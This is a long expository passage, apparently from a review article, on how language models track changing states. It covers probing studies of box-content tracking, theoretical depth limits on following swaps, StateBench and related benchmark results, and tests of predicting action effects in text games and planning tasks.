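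Their texts ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the", just before the model names an object. One set of probes had to give the location of each of the 100 possible objects, whichever box the question named. Another had to tell only whether each object was in the queried box. Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given text, so the scores that matter count only those that do:

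| What the probe must find | Best accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the seven boxes holds the object, if any | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Whether the object is in the queried box | nearly 0.9 | 0.5 |

A third set of probes could easily detect which objects the text had mentioned. So at the end of the text, CodeLlama's activations contain information about which objects exist and which are in the queried box, but little about which boxes hold the others.

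Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model keeps a fuller record earlier and drops it once the question names a box. Probes at the full stop after the last operation and at the other words of the question did worse than those at "the". They also tested whether the box number in each operation encodes that box's contents at that point. Those probes were right about 88 per cent of the time, but this figure is misleading because most objects are not in any given box. The probes found only 29 per cent of the objects that were in the box, and only 13 per cent of the objects they predicted to be there actually were. At the final "the", these figures were 63 and 57 per cent.

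Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model replays the operations layer by layer after reading the question. Suppose Box 1 first holds a spoon, then also a coin and finally also a key. If the model replayed these steps, a probe for the spoon alone should do best in an early layer and probes for the later contents in later layers. Instead, probes recovered the earlier contents in about the same layers as the final contents, only less accurately. The researchers conclude that the model collects the relevant facts from the whole text in parallel when the question comes, rather than updating a state as it reads.

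### Finding an object by its place in the text

To answer correctly, the model must connect an object with its box, which researchers call binding. Earlier studies of texts in which nothing changes found that models do this largely by storing a signal for an object's place in the list and using it to look up the object's name. Tang and colleagues asked whether models use the same mechanism for objects that a put operation adds.

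They ran CodeLlama on a text and on a copy with different objects, and replaced the output of one attention head at a time in the first run with its output from the second. A head matters if the replacement changes the probability of the correct object. They started with the heads that affect the answer most directly and worked backwards to the heads that feed them. The resulting circuit, a chain of components that together produce a behaviour, works as follows for a question about Box 1:

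1. At the earlier mention of Box 1, heads in early layers attend to the sentence that links it to an object and pick up the object's position.
2. At the box number in the question, heads in the middle layers attend to that earlier mention and copy the position.
3. At the final "the", other middle-layer heads attend to the box number in the question and retrieve the position from it.
4. Heads in later layers attend to the object at that position and raise the probability of its name.

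One experiment shows that the middle layers pass on an object's position in the initial description rather than its name. In the original text, jade was in Box 2 and was listed second. The researchers inserted activations from a text with different objects, where the contents of the queried Box 1 were listed second. The model then named jade, although jade was in the wrong box.

The circuits for put operations and for the initial description use mostly different heads in steps 1 and 2, but share many in steps 3 and 4. They also encode positions in nearly the same way. A put operation therefore seems to add another item for the model to look up, without changing an existing record of the box.

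The circuit explains how CodeLlama finds one object, but not how it would assemble a complete list. After a single put operation, the model's first word was a correct object 91 per cent of the time, but it gave the exact contents only 19 per cent of the time. It usually named only the objects from the initial description or only the ones just added.

### A removal tag that ignores the box

When an object is removed, the model must leave it out of its answer, which makes the mechanism harder to trace. Tang and colleagues compared the scores CodeLlama gives to possible next words with and without a sentence describing the removal. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects, but it raised the removed object's score least, so that object fell in the ranking. The effect was weaker but still present when the sentence removed the object from a box other than the one in the question.

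The researchers suspected that the model marks removed objects with a tag. They trained new probes, one for each pair of object and box, to distinguish objects that were in the box, had left it or had never been there. The probes could detect the removal both at the object's name in the remove sentence and at the box number that follows it. When the researchers erased the tag at the name in an early layer, the model listed the object in the box again. Erasing it at the box number did not have this effect, just as editing the board did not change the answers of the one-layer Othello network.

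The removal spills over to other boxes because the tag that affects the answer is attached only to the object's name, so it makes the model less likely to name that object for any box. This causes no errors in the original task, because each object exists only once and is in no box after someone removes it.

Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which the shortcut should fail. In one, Box 0 holds a pill, and Box 3 holds a jar and another pill. The text then says "Remove the pill from Box 0" and asks what is in Box 3, whose contents have not changed. A tag on "pill" should make the model wrongly omit the pill in Box 3. CodeLlama made this error in 56 per cent of such texts, and Llama-3.1-70B in 27 per cent. Erasing the tag at "pill" in the remove sentence eliminated 73 per cent of CodeLlama's errors and 74 per cent of Llama's.

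They tested two more situations, each with 300 texts. The table shows the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object, and the share of these failures that the best single-layer edit repaired.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: failures | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another box holds an object with the same name | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the object from a box it was not in | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
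| The text removes the object, then puts it in the queried box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The researchers predicted these failures from the mechanism before testing for them, which makes the tag explanation much more credible than one fitted to known errors. The repair is only partial because it deletes the tag without attaching it to the right box. If asked about Box 0, the model would probably say it contains the pill that is no longer there.

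The last row also shows that the tag cannot fully explain the larger model's behavior. If Llama-3.1-70B suppressed every removed object, it would fail when the object returns, but it failed in only about three of 300 texts. Tang and colleagues found signs of an additional mechanism that depends on the box, but could not identify it. Training on code does not seem to create the tag, since two of the three models without such training, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, also suppressed objects removed from other boxes.

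### How strong the evidence is

The failure to find all seven boxes depends partly on the use of linear probes. In Othello, linear probes recovered the board when discs were labeled "mine" and "yours", but not when they were labeled "black" and "white". The box probes looked for box numbers, while the put circuit uses positions in the text. If the model stores locations as these positions, a linear probe may not be able to convert them into box numbers. Each probe also reads a single vector, so it would miss a record spread over many words. The search at the box numbers makes such a record less likely but does not rule it out.

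CodeLlama-13B also tracks objects poorly. With the prompt that Tang and colleagues used for the probes, it gave a box's exact contents in 1.4 to 23.1 per cent of cases, depending on how many operations had affected the box. Some of the failures occurred because the prompt ended in "contains the", which does not allow the answer "nothing". Still, a model that often fails may lack a full record simply because it is bad at the task.

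Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast between the queried box and the rest. Its accuracy was 26.4 to 56.3 per cent with that prompt, but 57.3 to 91.3 per cent with two worked examples. Tang and colleagues ran the location probes without worked examples, so they did not examine the model when it tracks best. Worked examples may also change the mechanism. In CodeLlama, removing an object from a box near the queried box had a stronger effect than removing it from a distant box, but the difference disappeared when the prompt included examples.

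Finally, the models had to answer immediately, without a reasoning trace in which they could have updated a list of the contents, as models can do with a chess position. The experiments therefore support the conclusion for two models that answer directly, but they do not show how current reasoning models solve the task.

### Why Othello-GPT builds the whole board

In Othello-GPT, researchers can read the state of all 64 squares from a single vector after every move. The difference probably comes from the training task. Every token in an Othello game is a move, and whether a move is legal depends on the board, so a network that didn't track the board would make worse predictions throughout the game. In ordinary text, the next word rarely depends on what is in Box 4, and when it does, the model can still search the earlier sentences. Tang and colleagues cite research suggesting that pretraining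 does not encourage models to learn things not directly relevant to the task. Their experiments do not test whether the difference from Othello comes from how often the next token depends on the state, so this explanation is an inference.

The effects of an action also depend on the state in Othello, because the same move flips different discs on different boards. In the box task, every operation names the object and the box, so the last operation on an object determines where it is. Tang and colleagues suspect that models therefore have less need to keep a running record. An instruction such as "move everything in Box 1 to Box 2" would require knowing what was in Box 1 to tell what moved.

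Othello-GPT also works out the position largely in parallel, but it computes the state of the whole board each time, while CodeLlama seems to compute only that of the box in question.

### A state assembled on demand

An active inference agent starts from an estimate of the current state and predicts how that state would change under each policy. If Tang and colleagues are right, a model reading about boxes has no such complete estimate when the text ends, but it can work out parts of the state from the sentences and the signals that link objects to boxes and mark removals.

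The model may still be able to look ahead. The question "What would Box 3 contain if somebody moved the coin there?" names the box and the object, so the model can gather the relevant facts after reading it. Choosing an action is harder when nothing in the text indicates which facts matter, because the model would have to come up with the possible actions itself and gather the facts for each.

The number of layers may also be a constraint. The contents of the queried box are easiest to read near the last layers, so few layers remain to predict what a further action would change before the model produces its next word. Writing the contents down avoids this problem, because the model can attend to them from the first layer on when it produces later words. Even listing the final contents of all seven boxes seems to help. Kim and Schuster found that the GPT models were more accurate when they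 listed all seven than when they gave the contents of only one. In Tang and colleagues' tests with two worked examples, listing all seven raised CodeLlama's accuracy on boxes with two operations from 12.3 to 37.6 per cent.

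## How many changes a model can follow

In the box task, an object's location depends only on the last operation on it, so a model can answer by finding the sentence that describes that operation. This doesn't work when someone swaps covered cups, because what is in each position after a swap depends on what was in both positions before it, and therefore on the earlier swaps.

As with the moves of an Othello game, replaying the swaps one by one would take a transformer one layer per swap, so a model with 12 layers could follow at most 12 swaps. A longer text does not help, because it adds more vectors to each layer but no more layers. To follow more swaps than it has layers before it writes anything, a transformer needs a method other than replaying them.

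### Three ways to follow four swaps

Three cups hold a, b and c, from left to right. Somebody swaps the contents of positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Replaying the swaps takes four steps, each of which needs the result of the one before:

| Swap | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c |
| 1 and 2 | b | a | c |
| 2 and 3 | b | c | a |
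| 1 and 3 | a | c | b |
| 1 and 2 | c | a | b |

The second method combines neighbouring swaps without looking at the contents. The first two swaps together move the item in position 1 to position 3 and the other items one place to the left. The last two happen to have the same combined effect. Applying this move twice turns a, b, c into b, c, a and then into c, a, b, which is the right answer. The network can combine the swaps in each pair at the same time, so it needs two rounds instead of four steps. Each further round doubles the number of swaps covered, so eight swaps take three rounds and 1,000 take ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

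The network can first narrow down the answer by checking whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is called its parity. Three of the six possible arrangements (abc, bca and cab) take an even number of swaps to reach from abc, and the other three (bac, acb and cba) take an odd number, so four swaps can only produce one of the first three. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the swaps, so a few layers can compute it for a sequence of any length. The network still has to choose among the remaining three arrangements, for instance by the pairwise method.

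In its early rounds, the pairwise method computes transitions rather than states. A transition is what a stretch of swaps would do to any starting arrangement. This resembles action-conditioned prediction, although the swaps have already happened.

### What trained transformers learn

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for these methods inside GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. They trained the models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five items to output the arrangement after every step. Each step could be any rearrangement, not only a swap. The experiment therefore shows what transformers can learn when they are trained explicitly to output the state, which ordinary text does not require.

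To tell the methods apart, the researchers made a copy of each sequence with a different first step. They ran the network on the copy, but at one layer they replaced the activations for the first t positions with those from the original sequence. If the final answer changed to that of the original sequence, the network was still using information from those positions at that layer. They repeated this for every layer and every t. If a network replays the steps, information about the first step should advance by one position per layer, whereas with the pairwise method the distance should double with each layer.

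The trained models fell into two groups. Results for the first group matched the pairwise method. The second group showed the same pattern when the original and the copy ended in arrangements of the same parity. When the parities differed, restoring the middle-layer activations recovered part of the right answer but not its parity, because the network had already computed the parity in earlier layers.

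Linear probes supported this division. In both groups, the share of arrangements the probes could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the shortcut models, the probes could also read the parity in early layers. With three items, the probes at that stage gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if the network had narrowed six possibilities to three. The shortcut models also had attention heads, absent from the purely pairwise models, that attended mainly to odd-parity rearrangements.

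Li and colleagues found no sign that any model replayed the steps one by one. They caution that each method would produce its own patterns, but that finding those patterns doesn't prove a model uses the method, so the real mechanisms may be more complicated.

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the 100 steps they had trained on, and then failed abruptly. The pairwise models generally got further. The shortcut models still gave the right parity at lengths where they got the arrangement wrong. In a smaller experiment with five GPT-2 models, the two that learned the pairwise method could go from 25-step sequences to 50-step ones without further training, and the three that learned the shortcut could not.

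Which method a model learned depended partly on chance, since training on the same data in a different order could change the result. Model size had little effect on the choice of method. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the pairwise method, Pythia models trained from random weights tended to learn the shortcut, and GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Because models can learn different methods, two that are equally accurate on short sequences can differ a good deal in accuracy on longer ones. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either method for situations described in ordinary language.

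### What a fixed number of layers rules out

With enough changes, the pairwise method also needs more layers than a model has. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) proves that a chain of n dependent changes needs at least log₂(n + 1) layers, rounded up, which is ten layers for 1,000 changes. The proof assumes that attention in each layer can follow only one link between the items of information it has so far. It therefore does not rule out shortcuts that don't fit this assumption, such as finding the parity by counting swaps, which takes in all the swaps at once.

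Complexity theory gives a more general limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe TC⁰, the class of problems that extremely parallel computation can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. Transformers with fixed depth and numerical precision that grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in this class. Tracking three or four items through arbitrary rearrangements is in TC⁰, because it can be done with parity and similar counts.

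Following five items is harder, and is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, where the number of stages may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems that are not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track five items through sequences of every length. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Olmo Hybrid* that the hardest problems in NC¹ also include following the shell game and chess in certain notations.

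The theory concerns whether a model can follow swap sequences of every length, so it does not give a number of swaps at which a particular model must fail. In principle, 12 layers would be enough to combine 4,096 swaps in pairs, halving the number at each layer.

### Constants, overwriting, incrementing and swapping

Many everyday changes are simpler than swaps. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) divide state tracking into four levels of difficulty (r-trivial, aperiodic, soluble and general finite) and test them with a benchmark called StateBench.

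| Level | Example | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | x = 4, and x never changes | its only value |
| Overwriting | x = 4, later x = 2 | the latest assignment to x |
| Incrementing | x = x + 5 | the latest fresh value and all increments since |
| Swapping | x and y exchange values | possibly any earlier change to any variable |

At the third level, values wrap around after a maximum, like the hours on a clock. The order of the increments between two fresh values doesn't matter, so a network can add them up in parallel, but swaps can't be regrouped this way.

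Petty and colleagues generated each swapping problem first and derived the three easier versions from it. All four versions have the same number of variables and have assignments in the same places, so differences in the scores reflect the kind of change. The problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and up to 64,000 assignments. They come in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet instructions and descriptions of people moving between rooms.

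The levels also differ in how many of the changes matter. For each problem, the researchers measured the share of steps at which altering a value could affect the final result. The median was 0.08 for constants and overwriting but about 0.75 for incrementing and swapping. A model can overlook most lines in an overwriting problem and still answer correctly, while most single mistakes in a typical swapping problem could make the answer wrong. In short programs from an existing test of code understanding, the share clustered at both extremes, so the harder kind of tracking also occurs in real code.

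What transformers can solve in theory depends on how they are idealised. With ordinary attention and fixed-precision numbers, they can solve all of the first level, and nothing above it, for inputs of any length, though some other rounding rules let them solve part of the second. Petty and colleagues prove that transformers can solve all of the first three levels if precision grows with the logarithm of the length and each attention head averages over the positions that match best. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, these transformers can't solve all of the fourth level. This limit doesn't affect problems with two or four variables, so some of StateBench's swapping problems are no harder in this sense than incrementing.

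These results concern whether suitable weights exist. Training may not find them.

### Results on StateBench

Petty and colleagues trained small models of 275 million weights each on problems with 8 to 256 assignments. The transformers learned constants and overwriting at those lengths but did not generalise perfectly to longer ones. They handled sequences about ten times as long when they used one common way of encoding word positions, but without any position encoding their performance fell as soon as sequences exceeded the training lengths. They did not fully learn swapping even at the training lengths.

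For comparison, the researchers trained a recurrent model called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a matrix of numbers and updates it at every token, so the number of successive updates grows with the text. It solved the first three levels perfectly at up to 64,000 assignments. It also learned swapping at the training lengths, and its more expressive version still worked at about ten times those lengths.

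The open pretrained models received no training on the task and had to choose among five possible final states. Nearly all of them did well on constants. The two largest, with 7 billion weights, were right about 90 per cent of the time on overwriting but did worse on longer texts. On swapping, every model scored at chance at every length. This included a hybrid that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, so a suitable architecture was not enough. These figures are high estimates, because each is the model's best result in any of the six formats. Some models did far better when the problem appeared as "magic numbers" hidden in prose than as spreadsheet instructions.

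Petty and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write out the final state. All four did well on constants and overwriting. On incrementing and swapping, their accuracy fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An input of 10,000 tokens contains roughly 400 to 700 assignments, judging by the benchmark's median and maximum prompt lengths.

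The paper and its appendix do not specify the reasoning budget or output limit for these four models, or whether the models could run code. The failures are hard to interpret because a model that reaches its output limit before finishing its answer scores the same as one that loses track of the changes.

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, reran part of the benchmark with inputs of about 32,000 tokens and a known limit of 16,384 output tokens. The samples are small, with 30 problems per row, and Lee works for a company developing its own tracking method.

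| Model and level | Correct | Reached the limit | Correct with a code tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, incrementing | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, swapping | 4 | 24 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, incrementing | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swapping | 0 | 4 | 27 |

On incrementing, Opus was right on all 17 problems that it finished, so its low score reflects the output limit, not its ability to track changes. GPT-6 Sol also scored low, but it usually finished and was still wrong. Even with four times the output limit and high reasoning effort, it got only 4 answers right on incrementing and 1 on swapping.

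### How written steps relax the limit

A model can get around the depth limit by writing a reasoning trace, such as a list of what the boxes contain, because it can use what it has written from the first layer on. For the four swaps, it could write "bac", "bca", "acb" and "cab", working out only one swap per line.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this limit as the number of computations that can depend on one another in sequence. When the model answers directly, its depth alone fixes that number, but the paper shows that T intermediate steps raise it to T. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how many steps are needed. The gain is small if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the length, transformers can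 solve inherently sequential problems, including tracking five items, that they probably could not solve otherwise.

In Lee's own experiments, Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, gave the right result for 3 of 100 sequences of two rearrangements of five items without writing out the steps. When it wrote them out, it was right for 96 of 100, and it also solved every sequence of 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements and 24 of 25 sequences of 64.

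In another test, five people swapped rooms in pairs up to 1,000 times, and the models could not use code. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final rooms for all five of the longest documents. Four of the ten models tested, including GPT-6 Luna, got none of them right. The median length of Sonnet's traces grew in proportion to the number of swaps, as expected from the theory. It was 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or roughly 30 tokens per swap.

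Models that failed this test could still read the individual swaps but had difficulty combining them. When Lee had models list the swaps and a simple program applied them in order, all seven models tested this way at every length, including GPT-6 Luna, solved every document.

Models that write down every step can run out of room on very long inputs. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on swapped cups, piles of coins and other tasks with up to 512,000 tokens of input, and told them not to rely on code. Models with a reasoning trace had about 16,000 tokens for it. At Sonnet's rate, that would cover some 530 swaps, far fewer than such an input can contain. At the greatest length, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and other frontier models often did no better on cups and coins than simple guessing strategies. One Qwen model ran out of tokens while working through swap 817. In tests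 on open models with shorter inputs, doubling the limit to 32,000 tokens brought no clear further gain, so the limit was not the only problem.

The model also has to keep access to what it wrote. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* describes a 2026 experiment in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss carried out a long calculation through 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier results. The model kept track of the calculation when its earlier reasoning stayed in its input, but its success rate fell sharply when the software removed that reasoning. Moving the same text from the reasoning channel to the visible reply did not fix the problem, so the text served as working memory only in the form the model was used to.

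### Short and everyday sequences

Few ordinary stories contain hundreds of dependent changes, so failures at StateBench's longer lengths reveal little about how models handle such stories. Most everyday changes also overwrite the earlier state, so the latest relevant sentence is enough, as in the box task. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) attributes much of transformers' success to their ability to search the input for such passages.

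Models still make mistakes when a new value replaces an old one, for a reason unrelated to depth. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 dialogues in which users changed their stated preferences, and in 589 of them the model answered with an outdated one. In those cases, the model's activations contained the current preference, but it selected an old one. Probes on the activations gave the current preference an average probability of 84.8 per cent, compared with at most 6.4 per cent for control probes trained on shuffled labels.

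The depth limit also does not explain why Qwen3.8-27B failed on two rearrangements when it answered directly, because two changes need only a couple of rounds and the model has many more layers than that. Its answers typically repeated the latest rearrangement as if it were the new state, which suggests that it had not learned to combine the two in this format without writing anything out first. A model can therefore fail on a very short sequence even when its architecture could easily handle it. It might likewise fail to predict where two or three of its own actions would lead, because it may not have learned to use its layers for that purpose.

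## Predicting the result of a single action

A model that gives a wrong answer after a series of changes may have lost track of the state, or it may not know what one of the actions does. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) avoided the tracking problem by telling the model the true state. They also gave it an action and, in most versions of the test, the rules of the game, then asked it to write out the next state. This amounts to filling in one entry of a transition table like the one for the cup in the sink.

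The data come from 31 text games that people wrote to simulate scientific or everyday processes, such as boiling water, mixing paint or taking a photograph. An average state contains about ten objects, each with a list of properties such as its temperature, whether it is open and what it contains. To collect transitions, the researchers followed a winning sequence of actions through each game. At every state, they also recorded the result of every other valid action. This produced 76,369 transitions.

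### The tap and the water

In one of their examples, a cup stands in a sink and the action is "turn on sink". The game works out the result in two stages:

| | Sink | Cup in the sink | Stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | off | empty | off |
| After the direct effect | on | empty | off |
| After the environment's own effect | on | full of water | off |

The direct effect is s* = F_act(s, a), the environment's effect is s′ = F_env(s*), and the transition function is T(s, a) = F_env(F_act(s, a)). F_env does not take the action as an input, because the game applies the same rules at every time step, whatever the player has just done. Water runs into the cup because the tap is on and the cup is under it. If the cup were on a table, the direct effect of turning on the tap would be the same, but the cup would stay empty.

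The consequences that matter for choosing an action are often the environment's effects. For example, someone who turns on a tap usually wants the water, but a system that could predict only direct effects would predict that the tap would run without predicting that the cup would fill.

Wang and colleagues tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on each stage separately and on both together. When GPT-4 had to predict only the environment's effect, they gave it the correct result of the direct effect. GPT-4 wrote either the complete next state, including the unrelated stove, or only the differences. The test included 2,954 transitions, with up to ten dynamic and ten static ones for each verb.

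### GPT-4's results in 2024

When GPT-4 wrote out the complete next state, it got these shares of the dynamic transitions exactly right:

| Rules in the prompt | Direct effect | Environment's effect | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 77.1% | 38.6% | 59.9% |
| Written by GPT-4 from the game's code | 76.1% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| None | 70.8% | 24.4% | 54.1% |

The scores for predicting both stages at once are higher than those for predicting the environment's effect because many complete transitions involve only a direct change. For instance, when a player takes an apple, nothing else may happen.

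GPT-4's best score on the environment's effect was 49.7 per cent, when it wrote only the differences and used rules it had generated itself. In the same format, it scored 22.2 per cent with human rules and 22.3 per cent with no rules. Wang and colleagues report no obvious difference between the human and generated rules. That is true of direct effects and complete transitions, but not of the environment's effect in this format.

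Removing the rules lowered accuracy on direct effects by only about six points, since opening a door or turning on a device has much the same effect in every game. The environment's effects depend more on the game's design. One rule, for example, sets how many degrees an object on a stove warms up per time step, which nobody could know without being told. The rules also mattered for predicting the score and whether the game had ended, which GPT-4 got right in 92.1 per cent of cases with its own rules and 61.5 per cent without any.

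GPT-4 made few errors on most properties with only two values, such as open or closed. Its errors were concentrated on properties that required arithmetic (a temperature), everyday knowledge (a camera's aperture) or scientific knowledge (whether a bulb in a circuit lights up). When it predicted an action's direct effect and the environment's effect together, it also left some properties unchanged that it had updated correctly when it predicted the environment's effect alone.

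In a small comparison on five games, four of the researchers were right on 80 per cent of transitions and GPT-4 on 49 per cent. However, the researchers had picked the five games on which GPT-4 did worst at direct effects, and sampled the transitions so that GPT-4 would be right on about half of them where possible. The 49 per cent therefore reflects the sampling, and the size of the gap means little. The paper also describes the human task inconsistently, as predicting direct effects in the text and complete transitions in the table. Still, the comparison suggests that many of the transitions GPT-4 got wrong were predictable from the information in the prompt.

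### A predictor that never changes anything

"Nothing changes" was the right answer in five of six cases for the cup in the sink. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the text-game dataset in *RLVR-World* and found that the same answer was right for over 85 per cent of the training transitions.

The output format also affects static and dynamic scores differently. With the human-written rules, GPT-4 got 73.8 per cent of static environmental effects right when it had to write out the whole state, and 92.3 per cent when it had to list only the differences, which for a static effect means returning an empty list. On dynamic effects, listing only the differences lowered its score from 38.6 to 22.2 per cent. An average over both kinds could therefore rise even if the model became worse at predicting change.

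Static transitions can still test whether a model tracks the state, because an action's effect may depend on it. In these games, a player can put an object into a container only if the player is holding the object, the object is movable, and the target is an open container. To predict that nothing happens, a model has to detect that one of these conditions isn't met. Other static cases are easy to identify from the wording, such as an example in the prompt where the player tries to eat a dishwasher with a dirty plate.

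GPT-4's score of 77.1 per cent on dynamic direct effects is good evidence that its predictions depend on the action, because a system that ignored the action could be right only where different actions have the same outcome. The score is weaker evidence that GPT-4 uses the state, because a rule such as "after 'turn on', set the device to on" works in most states.

Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues score each transition separately. The dataset would allow a stricter test because it contains many actions from the same state. Researchers could pair actions that start from the same state but lead to different ones, and give credit only if the model predicts both results correctly. GPT-4's best score on dynamic direct effects was 77.1 per cent, so if its errors were independent, it would get both actions right in about 59 per cent of pairs (0.771² ≈ 0.59). But errors may cluster in particular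 states or properties, so the real figure could be quite different.

### Training a small model on the transitions

Wu and colleagues started with a model of only 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained to write reasoning traces. They improved it in two stages:

1. They had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, reason about transitions in which the state changes. They kept 4,237 responses that reached the right answer and trained the small model to imitate them.
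2. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A program scored the answers by comparing each predicted state with the true one.

They tried two scoring rules for the second stage. The binary rule gives 1 point for a completely correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other rule gives partial credit, R = 0.1p + 1.0q + 0.2c, where p is the share of all properties that are right, q is the same share among properties that should change, and c is 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise.

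| Model | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 11.98% | 0.08% | 7.11% |
| After imitation | 38.88% | 24.21% | 32.87% |
| After reinforcement learning, binary score | 73.57% | 33.14% | 57.01% |
| After reinforcement learning, partial credit | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| GPT-4, same answer format | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

Wu and colleagues say that their model rivals GPT-4's overall performance, though they acknowledge that it falls short where the state changes. The overall scores imply that about 41 per cent of the test transitions changed the state. A program that always answered "nothing changes" would score about 59 per cent overall, which is more than the model trained with the binary score and only about six points less than GPT-4. Wu and colleagues also compared only models that write the differences, but GPT-4 scored higher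 on changed states, at 59.9 per cent, when it wrote them out in full.

The 33.80 per cent on changed states is still a large gain from almost nothing. Part of the gain probably comes from better formatting, since the untrained model failed 88 per cent of the time even when the right answer was that nothing had changed. The training and test transitions also come from the same collection of games, so the model may have learned how these particular games work rather than how to apply unfamiliar rules.

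Wu and colleagues trained the same small model to predict how a web page changes after a click or another user action. A predicted change counted as correct only if it matched the true one character for character. The model's F1 score was 49.94 per cent after imitation and 65.11 per cent after reinforcement learning.

Few scores are available for newer frontier models on the text-game transitions. *World Models*, a survey from June 2026, still cites GPT-4's 59.9 per cent as evidence that current models are limited as simulators, although the tested version was more than two years old by then. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, another survey from June 2026, says that models trained on transitions outperform models that are only prompted, and calls this one of the field's most consistent findings.

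### Preconditions and effects

Research on automated planning offers a more formal test. A state s is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must be true before it can be performed; add effects add(a), which it makes true; and delete effects del(a), which it makes false. The action is applicable if s contains all of pre(a). Applying it removes the delete effects from s and then adds the add effects, so the next state is T(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

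*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) turns 13 planning worlds into yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions in ordinary language. Some ask whether an action can be taken in the current state, and others ask which facts hold after it. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o averaged 78.40 per cent and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, averaged 87.31 per cent.

A planner, however, has no list of options to choose from, so Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) asked for complete answers in *ACPBench Hard*. In one example, four packages, a truck and an aeroplane are at the same place, and the action is to load package p3 into the truck. The right answer is that "p3 is in the truck" becomes true and "p3 is at this place" becomes false, and an answer with any other change scores zero. For an applicability question about a state like this, the answer would have to list every possible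 action, including the eight ways to load one of the four packages into the truck or the aeroplane, as well as driving and flying.

On effects, o1-preview scored 89 per cent, but every model tested had very low accuracy on listing the applicable actions. The difference persists in newer open models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, report that Qwen3.5-27B, with a reasoning trace, gave all the effects correctly for 76.2 per cent of questions and listed all the applicable actions for 39.2 per cent. They also compared question formats. These are the average scores:

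| Question | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this action change? | 85% | 83% | 46% |
| Which actions are possible now? | 82% | 79% | 16% |
| Which action can never become possible? | 63% | 66% | 3% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions and 25 per cent on four-option multiple choice, so scores in these formats are not directly comparable. Listing every possible action correctly is also much harder than judging a single one. If a model judged each of 50 candidate actions correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole list right only 36 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score low on lists while knowing each action's preconditions fairly well. Still, an agent that has to compare its possible actions must first find them without being given a set of options.

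Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3.5 models to tell whether a proposed answer was valid. For questions about effects, the probes were right 88 per cent of the time, and in 45 per cent of cases the probe was right while the model's own verdict was wrong. The models may therefore represent the effects of an action better than their answers suggest, though some of the difference may come from the probes' training.

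To test whether all these questions draw on a single ability, Huang and colleagues fitted statistical models of which questions each language model got right. The best-fitting one gave every language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and every question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Questions about effects mainly required θ₁, which rose with model size and with reasoning traces. Questions about what could ever become true or possible mainly required θ₂, which hardly improved with either. Listing the applicable actions was difficult in both respects, perhaps because a model must search through all the candidate actions as well as know about each one.

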